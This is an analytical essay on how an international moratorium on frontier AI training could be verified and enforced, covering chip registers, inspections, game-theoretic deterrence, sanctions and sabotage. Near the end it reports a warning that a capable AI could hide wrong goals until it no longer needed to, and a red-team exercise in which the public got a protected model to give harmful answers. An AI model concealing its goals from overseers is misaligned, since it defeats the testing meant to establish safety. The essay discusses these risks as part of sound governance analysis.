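### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

A count of AI chips would begin at the few factories that make the chips and their memory. Inspectors could record each chip when TSMC or another manufacturer fabricates it, then follow it through testing, packaging and installation.

Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

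One precedent is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years it allowed inspectors to wait outside certain former missile factories, weigh departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them. Chips are harder to police this way because they are small and inspectors cannot tell from the outside what a chip can do.

Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because Nvidia's and TSMC's records do not cover the chips that China makes for itself. Older chips are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15%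 of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

The number of chips inspectors miss matters more than the percentage, because even a small percentage could be enough for a large training run. If inspectors found 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing. If these were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks. Even a count that was 99.9% complete would leave enough chips to complete the same run in under five months. These are worst cases, since the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners.

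### What smuggling shows about chip counts

Smuggling shows how easily sellers can lose track of advanced AI chips, despite American restrictions on sales to China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements can be true, because a company can sell lawfully to one buyer without knowing where the chips go next. Huang blamed a global supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

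The scale of chip smuggling into China is uncertain. MIRI's draft estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. A year later, senators were still pressing Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how many chips had reached the country (Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Even 100,000 H100s would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month if one organisation had them all.

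Chip smuggling might decrease if China joined a moratorium. China has no duty to enforce American export controls, but as a member it would have promised to register every large cluster, and its officials could search company records and premises that American investigators cannot reach. Chips already smuggled would remain a problem because they are missing from the sales records other countries would use to check China's register. The register would also need to list customers as well as locations, because someone else can use a chip remotely while it stays where the seller thinks it is. American lawmakers worry that Chinese companies use restricted chips this way.

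### Finding large sites

Data centres give off a lot of heat, so analysts can often identify them in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of large cooling towers would look odd on a building that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have them. A site with 1,000 H100s would probably use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. With 100 H100s, a site's cooling units would look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

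In a small test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state had tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, nobody could fully rule out its existence, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

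Electricity records offer a second source of evidence, because a data centre's demand stays high day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady, high demand, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A state with a secret site could also stop power companies from handing over their records. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but unlike satellites they need permission to fly over. Satellites are therefore the only one of these tools that a rival could always use.

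### Inspecting declared and suspected sites

Once inside, an inspector can easily recognise a large data centre, count the chips and compare them with the register. Tamper-proof cameras and seals could then show whether anyone moved the chips. Resident inspectors are normal in other industries. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place that another country suspects. The host country would have to admit them within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. That would be far too few for a general search. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 1 MW. Inspectors would need good evidence from other sources to choose a site.

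The draft also has a weakness that could defeat its purpose. Its executive council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote. A veto would still look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence of a violation than finding undeclared chips.

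Military and intelligence data centres would be the most sensitive, so the draft would let them rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Governments are unlikely to accept anything stricter, but checks would then be weakest where a secret government project would be most likely.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors at a declared site must distinguish training from running existing models for customers. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that run an existing one. Inspectors could therefore fit slow network cables that allow ordinary use but make large-scale training impractical. Advances in distributed training would make this method less effective.

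Permitted training requires closer inspection. A developer could declare each job and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would then choose a stretch of the run, repeat it from one saved copy with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matched the next copy. A mismatch would suggest a false declaration. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time, since an accurate record of one job does not rule out an undeclared one.

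Future chips could report their activity or block unapproved work. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that researchers would need two to five years to make these features secure against secret tampering by a state. Replacing existing chips might take another four years, although MIRI hopes technicians could modify them in one or two if governments had already located them.

Until then, if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can take the cruder step of requiring the owner to switch them off and checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort. Better monitoring is therefore needed less to stop prohibited training at known sites than to let people keep using existing models. Few governments would sign a moratorium that didn't allow this.

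These checks could expose sensitive information to rivals. MIRI's draft would bar inspectors from removing data from a training site, but the agreement's technical body would have to pass everything it received to both the US and Chinese governments. Read literally, the draft would give each government access to information about the other's best methods, which is hard to reconcile with its promises to protect trade secrets.

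Inspectors might also have to monitor how people use existing models. Many AI companies already run software that looks for dangerous requests, and they could have it look for AI research too. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software checked every request, and customers might object to anyone looking at their requests.

### Checking restricted research

AI research leaves fewer traces than training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments might use to check a research ban. Eight are meant to uncover or discourage secret projects, twelve cover organisations that have declared themselves, five cover declared chips, and three are meant to stop models, methods and data from spreading. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

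No known technique could reliably find every computing cluster with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Scher cites a study of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed no more than that to work out about half of the new methods in those models. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

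Scher's most promising idea relies on this need for scale. Inspectors would review the code for every large training run on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had declared or published. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research elsewhere. The review could stop a secret laboratory from using a discovery in the world's largest data centres, though not from making it.

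For declared organisations, Scher favours AI software that reads code, experiment logs and documents and reports only possible violations, so foreign inspectors would learn little about lawful work. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the software had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it into missing something. Other measures could start almost immediately. For example, several employees from different parts of a company could regularly certify that they knew of no prohibited work, much as American executives certify financial accounts under threat of criminal penalties. Certification would cost little, but it would not work if the employees were prepared to lie.

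Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Even that much effort could matter if AI systems did most of the work. A secret project would then need a capable model and enough chips, but few human experts, so there would be fewer people to watch or question.

Scher warns that governments could also use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that reads researchers' work devices is particularly open to abuse, while a confidential channel for whistleblowers carries much less risk.

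### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would be the most effective way to find secret projects. Agencies can watch for unusual hiring, chip purchases and payments. American and Russian arms treaties have long protected part of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the satellites and other sensors the other uses to check compliance. Intelligence is harder to use in public, because a government may have to choose between revealing how it obtained its evidence and asking other countries to trust its claims without seeing that evidence.

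Inspectors could interview the people most able to build a frontier model. MIRI's draft puts the technical staff of the leading companies at around 5,000, a manageable number. The draft would allow a researcher's own government to oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but a researcher on a secret state project would be unlikely to speak freely in front of an official. Polygraph tests would not solve this, because scientists have not established that they work for screening, although the CIA requires its staff to take them.

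A large secret project needs builders, technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might report it. The draft would forbid retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards, modelled on the US financial regulator's programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments may dislike foreigners paying their citizens to reveal state secrets, and asylum helps only people who can leave. Someone who reports on a closed military facility from inside would run a far greater risk than an employee who reports a company. The prospect of a report may still deter officials, since they cannot know in advance who will make one.

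### Evaluators inside AI companies

Leading AI companies began to open their offices to outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in agreed categories, such as customer data and details of model designs. METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

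Evaluators inside a company can notice things that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing also applies to a moratorium, since an evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages could learn about a prohibited run before it starts.

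The arrangement has already produced some public disagreement, which an evaluator that depended entirely on Anthropic's goodwill might have kept to itself. Anthropic judged that the models it had in July 2026 had not crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

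Companies differ in the access they give outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier company to admit several evaluators who have editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

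Evaluators whom AI companies choose and invite in provide useful practice for treaty inspections, but they could not replace treaty inspectors. Neither the Chinese nor the American government would have much reason to trust evaluators chosen by the other country's companies. These evaluators also cannot see secret sites run by someone else. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and a rival government would most want to check that information.

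### What weapons inspections have caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed system for monitoring compliance across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept the rules. Intelligence from member states has also helped it investigate hidden work in North Korea and Iran.

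The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also provides for inspections. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and destroyed most of them under international verification. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has done so. Such a right does little to enforce a treaty if governments consider it too provocative to use. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty's investigators later concluded that its government had continued to use chemical weapons.

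The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. The cloning bans have no inspectors either, but governments had little to gain from breaking them.

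The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a major power can break a treaty on a huge scale for well over a decade, and that an insider may reveal more than satellites can. It does not prove that inspectors would have stopped the programme, because laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as laboratories that make weapons, and a small one can fit in an ordinary building. A large AI data centre is more like a nuclear plant, which inspectors can find, visit and watch, but a cluster of 100 chips or a team looking for a better training method is harder to detect, more like a biological laboratory.

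Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not detect violations and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

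## Deterring and answering violations

Governments can know about a violation and still fail to stop it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the dispute was still unresolved when the United States withdrew in 2019. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite United Nations sanctions.

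A 1989 US government paper on verifying limits to long-range nuclear weapons distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. With AI, countermeasures may have to be ready within months.

### How long a country would have to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. Gan, an economist, wanted a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

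One country leads and the other is six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, because the agreement stops work on more capable models but not the installation of chips. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but fades as the gap narrows because less remains to copy. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the time it needed to catch a leader that had stopped would be

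catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from research. With *δ* at 0.106 and *u* at 4.4, this gives about 16 months. In the full model the follower's research speeds up as its compute and capability grow, so it catches up in 12 months, still twice the original lead.

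The leader's response has to take effect before then. Its response window is therefore the catch-up time minus however long it needs to restart.

If both countries comply, the gap between their models stays the same. But chips accumulate, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of them and catches up faster. It takes 8.61 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who took ten months to notice a secret programme would find it before the follower caught up if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

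### When both countries would keep the agreement

Each country in Gan's game chooses between complying and secretly advancing. In arbitrary units, a breakout the rival does not answer in time is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had complied.

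Monitoring changes this if the rival restarts after catching a cheat, which turns the breakout into an open race. Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and cheating stops paying when

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to stay in. Each pays 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing:

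*m* ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. From then on, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value to each country.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (an open race is worth 1.0) |
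|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 0.0556 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The monitoring in the table gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter a calculating government, which would gain 0.7 by escaping detection but lose 1.5 if caught. A reckless government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, far more than either country in the example would accept.

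Even when both conditions hold, cooperation is only possible, not assured. If each country expects the other to race, both will still race.

### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (limit of the model) |
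| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes compliance safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. With monitoring at half the cost, deterrence still holds at month 31.8. After that date, the game no longer applies because the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

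A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the monitoring cost would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, short enough for an agreement between such rivals to start.

This matters for the United States and China because the follower in the main example does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. China had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States in the large clusters that Epoch AI identified in 2025. In Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute and a six-month lag would catch up in about 8.7 months, and the agreement would hold for about five months. With a three-month lag, close to the one Raschka measured for the best open Chinese model, the country would catch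 up in just over five months and the agreement could not start. Copying would shorten both catch-up times.

Governments could slow the shrinking of this window by limiting new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would let its council cap annual production for this reason. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a complete freeze on new chips would keep it open. In practice, software progress would still shorten it if some research continued despite the agreement.

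### What Gan's model assumes and leaves out

The dates illustrate how the conditions interact and do not predict how long a treaty would last. Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and chose illustrative values for the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring. There is no evidence for how much a government values survival compared with control over AI. Small changes in the assumptions can change the dates. If the leader expected to end an open race with 55% of the control instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would end in month 10.8.

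Gan also holds constant, at 12 months, the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank too, and a 12-month advance by the leader were decisive, the agreement would end in month 12.4.

A more basic assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower would have nothing left to copy once it was ahead. The breakout would therefore be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to launch a cyberattack.

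The game has one round of decisions, with no renegotiation or false alarms. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier, while false alarms would probably make it harder. The game also includes only two countries, so it doesn't account for a third breaking out while those two watch each other.

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes resources but not the security risk of being watched. In a 2020 paper on why arms control is so rare, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. MIRI's draft notes, for example, that gathering chips in declared sites would make them easier to disable. A register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. If this risk raised the effective cost of monitoring by about three-quarters, the agreement in Gan's main example could not start.

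### Resuming development

In Gan's game, the compliant country can respond to a violation only by restarting its own programme, much as the United States responded to Russian cheating by leaving the missile treaty. A country can do this without seeking permission or attacking anyone. But restarting ends the moratorium and gives other compliant countries a reason to restart too.

The threat to restart also has to be credible. In Gan's main example, restarting recovers 1.2 units of strategic value and costs 0.8 in development and added risk, so a government would restart. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the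 threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4.

If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is only slightly better than racing, so the agreement lasts 0.1 months. A moratorium that relied on this threat would therefore work best when governments considered a race dangerous but survivable. MIRI's staff expect superintelligence to kill everyone, which may be why their draft relies on sanctions and force instead.

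In Gan's example, a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months, so a government would want to keep its chips and training staff ready to restart. A rival could reasonably see these preparations as a plan to break out.

Resuming training would be a last resort against a country outside the agreement, since the members would be giving up their own restraint to compete with it. They might have time to try other measures first. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up.

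### Sanctions

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint. If its explanation did not satisfy the other governments, the council could order extra monitoring, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans would normally come before any use of force.

However, the United States or China could veto a joint response to its own violation, just as it could veto a challenge inspection. Both also have a veto in the UN Security Council. Each could still sanction the other on its own, but sanctions would be expensive for both countries and would invite retaliation.

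Past sanctions have worked slowly or not at all. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, but Iran did not agree to broad limits on its nuclear programme until 2015, and the Council lifted most of the sanctions in return. Nine years is too long to wait if a rival could catch up in nine months. Sanctions are more useful before a breakout, against a government that is refusing inspectors or building up unregistered chips.

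Sanctions can also be used to press outsiders to join. MIRI's draft would first offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions if that failed. A small country with no frontier developers might see little reason to refuse. But North Korea was willing to bear heavy sanctions for a weapon it considered essential to its survival, and a country that saw frontier AI the same way might do the same.

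### Denying chips

Under the draft, only members could own or run powerful AI hardware. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. Even members would find chip-making equipment harder to obtain than chips, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. If these measures proved too weak, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

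Export controls have several precedents. During the Cold War, Western countries jointly restricted exports of semiconductors and other technology to the communist bloc. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still controls trade in nuclear equipment, and the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China. Such controls carry less risk of war than an attack, but China already regards the American ones as an attempt to hold it back. A permanent two-tier system could provoke the same resentment elsewhere and give excluded countries a reason to develop their own chips.

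Denial also doesn't affect chips already installed. Gan calculates that halving the growth of a follower's research capacity would add only 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion, for instance by better protecting the leader's methods, would add 2.9 months. Restricting hardware therefore gives the leader a little more time to respond but would not stop a breakout already under way.

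Remote shutdown would be much faster. MIRI's draft suggests that American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's registered clusters. Chips could also require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either system would give hackers a valuable target and tempt a government to use it in an unrelated crisis, and a careful violator would use chips without the switch.

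### Sabotage and force

Governments might also threaten to wreck a prohibited project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Countries would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. The threat could work without a treaty or help enforce one.

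*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how responses could escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Both cyberattacks and physical strikes have precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 a bombing campaign against Iraq followed its failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors.

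These cases show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but the cases are weak evidence that force would work here. Iran still had a nuclear programme 15 years after Stuxnet. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Bombing a data centre would also not destroy copies of model weights stored elsewhere.

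*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to further criticisms. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. They also fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing to superintelligence creates this danger anyway. They add that threats would still slow a determined country by forcing it to spend on defences, and could steer it away from the riskiest methods. These are reasonable grounds for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but less convincing grounds for preferring it to a moratorium with good inspections, which would give governments less cause to attack without solid evidence.

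Another dispute is over how quickly AI able to improve itself might reach superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that it might happen within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. They would treat fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people, as the main red line.

That line is harder to draw than it was in 2025, because AI now does much of the work. Even with inside access, METR could only roughly estimate AI's contribution at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that governments would find it harder to observe rivals' progress than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

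Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the same proposal. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers prepare for sabotage even when the stakes are low. The option would therefore probably exist, though a president would still have to decide to use it.

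Sabotage also depends on weak defences. Hendrycks and Khoja note that large data centres are hard to bury and that most AI companies have lax security. But the companies have good reasons to improve it, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to protect its models from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

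MIRI's draft would allow force within limits. Any member with credible evidence of a prohibited project could sabotage it, seize its chips or attack its hardware, normally as a last resort. The attacker would have to state publicly what its targets are and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or seek to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. But the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against its own attack. In a dispute between those two, it would be easier for one to attack lawfully than for the council to agree on sanctions.

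The same rules would apply to countries that had never joined. The draft justifies this as self-defence, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Many international lawyers reject attacks to stop a threat that is not yet imminent, and a country that had never joined would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. Supporters can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties but did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, from building nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, membership would not matter. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

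### Making a breakout less valuable

Some analysts would rely less on punishment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

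Resilience could also support a moratorium, because a country that can withstand a rival's temporary lead gives the rival less reason to seek that lead. In Gan's formula, reducing the value of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 to 2.9 would shorten the critical window from 6.89 months to about 4.3. The agreement would then still hold at month 24, without extra monitoring or threats against anyone outside it.

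## Setting the duration, renewal and end

Countries need a rule for ending a moratorium even if they all comply with it. The rule matters most when governments disagree about whether to end it, because the default in the agreement's text then applies.

| Design | What happens if governments cannot agree on a change | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Training resumes on a set date | It lapses before researchers have made AI safer |
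| Term renewed by vote | Training resumes when the term runs out | A major power refuses to renew or demands a concession for its vote |
| Halt until safety conditions are met | The halt continues | Nobody can tell whether developers have met the conditions |
| Permanent ban | The ban continues | It outlasts its reasons, or countries that want the benefits leave or cheat |

### Terms that run out

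A fixed term is the easiest promise to make because each government knows how long it must hold back. In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The Americans and British had offered to stop for one year at a time, and none of the three had signed a binding agreement. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, so the pause continued without an end date.

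The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested a weapon on 1 September. It carried out dozens more tests that autumn, including the largest explosion people have ever caused, so it had probably been preparing during the halt. The United States resumed within weeks. In 1962 there were 178 nuclear tests worldwide, more than in any other year. Tension over Berlin and Cuba contributed to this burst, as did the backlog of weapons that both sides wanted to test. Restraint returned in 1963, when the two countries and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

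AI companies could prepare for an expiry date in the same way. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expected a limit to lapse would spend the last months getting ready, so governments might have to restrict the preparations too. A known date would also let lobbyists plan when to concentrate their efforts.

Renewal by vote lets governments take account of what they have learned, but any major power can refuse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed no further extension, so the countries would have needed a new treaty at a time when they could hardly negotiate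 one. By contrast, members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first agreed to it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### Conditions that are hard to assess

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. It also asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Officials set no end date, but promised to assess the risks and benefits and then adopt a policy for reviewing such research. They lifted the pause in December 2017, when the policy was ready.

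That condition was easy to check because officials only had to publish a policy, not show that the experiments had become safe. Scientists still disagreed about whether they were. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another pause in federal funding while officials wrote a stricter policy. A moratorium on AI training could end similarly, with new procedures in place but the danger unresolved.

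Conditions based on safety itself are harder to write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, suggests lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a "years-long track record" of solving problems and agree that their methods work. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. The draft leaves the details open, so a government that wanted to resume training could interpret these conditions much more loosely than one that did not.

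Even a precise test can give a misleading result. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers later opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a moratorium that ended on the first result would have ended too soon.

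Some failures might not appear in any test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warns in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable AI with the wrong goals could recognise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. A long period without accidents would then be weak evidence of safety. Finke adds that people who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause accidents.

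### Bans that outlast their reasons

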